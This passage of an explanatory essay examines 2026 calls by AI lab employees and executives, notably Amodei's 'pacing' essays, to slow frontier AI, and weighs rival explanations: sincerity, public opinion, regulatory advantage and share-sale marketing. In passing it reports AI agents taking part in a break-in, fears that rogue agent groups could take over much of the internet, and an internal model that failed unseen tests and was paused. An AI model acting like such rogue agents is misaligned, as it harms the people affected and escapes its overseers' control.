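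The letter was more cautious than some of the headlines about it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the letter asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. OpenAI supported the idea in a statement quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying it expected that the world would need to pace AI's progress "at some point in the future".

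The signatories asked the government to act because a company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to its rivals. Laboratories might therefore keep racing even if they would all prefer to slow down. Anthropic had used the same argument in February to justify dropping its promise. An agreement among the companies could solve this, but agreements between competitors can be illegal, and it would be hard to check that each company was keeping to one.

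### The executives' calls for a slowdown

On 4 June Anthropic published a report warning that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years. The company suggested that a slowdown might help, provided that other companies agreed and somebody could enforce it. It went further on 12 September, when Amodei wrote in an essay, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

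In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and the break-in had shown him what a group of badly behaved agents might do if it were more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet. He adds that slowing down would give the public more time to deliberate, but he does not present public hostility as a reason to slow down.

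His plan had three steps:

1. Each company would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", so that they could check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, and by November it had begun working with such evaluators. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes a law that would require risk assessments and limit AI systems that improve themselves.

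Other executives were taking similar positions. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had told OpenAI's staff he was considering a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, responded favourably to Amodei's essay.

### Four explanations

People who think the executives are sincere can point out that OpenAI paused work it was paying for, inside research systems that no customer could see. Amodei has also warned about AI for years, and he asked the Senate for regulation in 2023. The best evidence would be a company that slowed down for a long time while its rivals did not. Anthropic's decision in February counts against that, and OpenAI's pauses were too short to settle the question.

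In May, Axios reported that executives at several frontier laboratories were surprised to learn how unpopular AI was. By August, Amodei was responding to public hostility. In *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, Ma (2026) quotes him as telling critics who blamed his warnings for the backlash that people worried companies or governments were "cooking up some new way to screw them over". Yet he said the best reply would be "actually curing cancer", according to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026), and that would require more progress in AI.

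Polls don't explain the timing very well. Public opinion on the pace of AI barely moved in 2026, while the executives changed their position within a few months. If they had mainly wanted to please the public, they would probably also have started with jobs and electricity bills, which people notice more than the security of a research computer. Internal messages that discussed polls before a pause would be strong evidence that the executives were responding to public opinion, and California's lawsuit might reveal some.

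A third possibility is that the leading companies want rules that burden their rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A limit on the rate of progress could make it harder for others to catch up. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, objected in August that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He also thought it would handicap the United States against China.

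The details of the rules would help to show whether a company was trying to hold back its competitors. If it was, it would favour strict requirements that it already met and that smaller companies could not afford. The weak draft bill that Anthropic circulated in the autumn suggests that it was trying to avoid burdens on itself. A speed limit like the one Amodei proposed in November would also restrict whichever company was ahead.

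Both Anthropic and OpenAI were also **preparing to sell shares** to the public. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion. Anthropic's June report came days after it confidentially filed for its share sale, and a research centre at Fudan University in China drew attention to the timing in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Critics call such warnings "doom marketing", because saying a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power.

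Investors do not usually pay more for a company that promises to develop its products more slowly, but they may want reassurance that it can avoid lawsuits and keep building data centres. The investment bank Jefferies told clients in the spring that local opposition to data centres was "sapping confidence" among investors, according to Axios. Public hostility might therefore influence the laboratories through their shareholders. This explanation would be more likely if the companies lost interest in pacing development soon after their share sales.

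The laboratories probably have more than one of these motives. The risk of losing staff and alarm about particular failures best fit the timing of OpenAI's pauses. The motives for the executives' public calls are harder to separate, because a company loses little by asking everybody to slow down until a slowdown happens. Amodei's September essay also appeared only days after an Anthropic employee resigned over safety, as Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) noted, quoting The New York Times.

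### Why customers have little power

In early September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it lacked the computing power to serve them. This happened while safety researchers were resigning and newspapers were running many stories about rogue AI agents. A company that is turning customers away has little to fear from a small boycott, and might even welcome the spare capacity.

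Customers who do leave usually go to another frontier laboratory. Someone who deleted ChatGPT in March and subscribed to Claude punished OpenAI but still paid for frontier research. To stop funding it, they would have to give up frontier models.

Much of the money also comes from businesses. In 2025 they provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and Semafor reported that the company's revenue grew 14-fold in the second quarter of 2026. A firm that has built its software around a model may find it expensive to switch, and its managers are more likely to judge the model on price and performance than on the news. OpenAI has depended more on individual subscribers, which may be one reason it gave way over GPT-4o and the surveillance terms.

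Customers also cannot object to a model they never see. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company disclosed its agents' part in the break-in, describes a model for long tasks that only OpenAI's staff were using. The model failed in ways the company's usual tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to it. The public learned of this only because OpenAI chose to publish it.

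Employees can see such models, and the laboratories compete to hire them. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies become much more interested in a practice after a few recruits have mentioned it. This account flatters Anthropic, but it fits what happened at Google in 2018.
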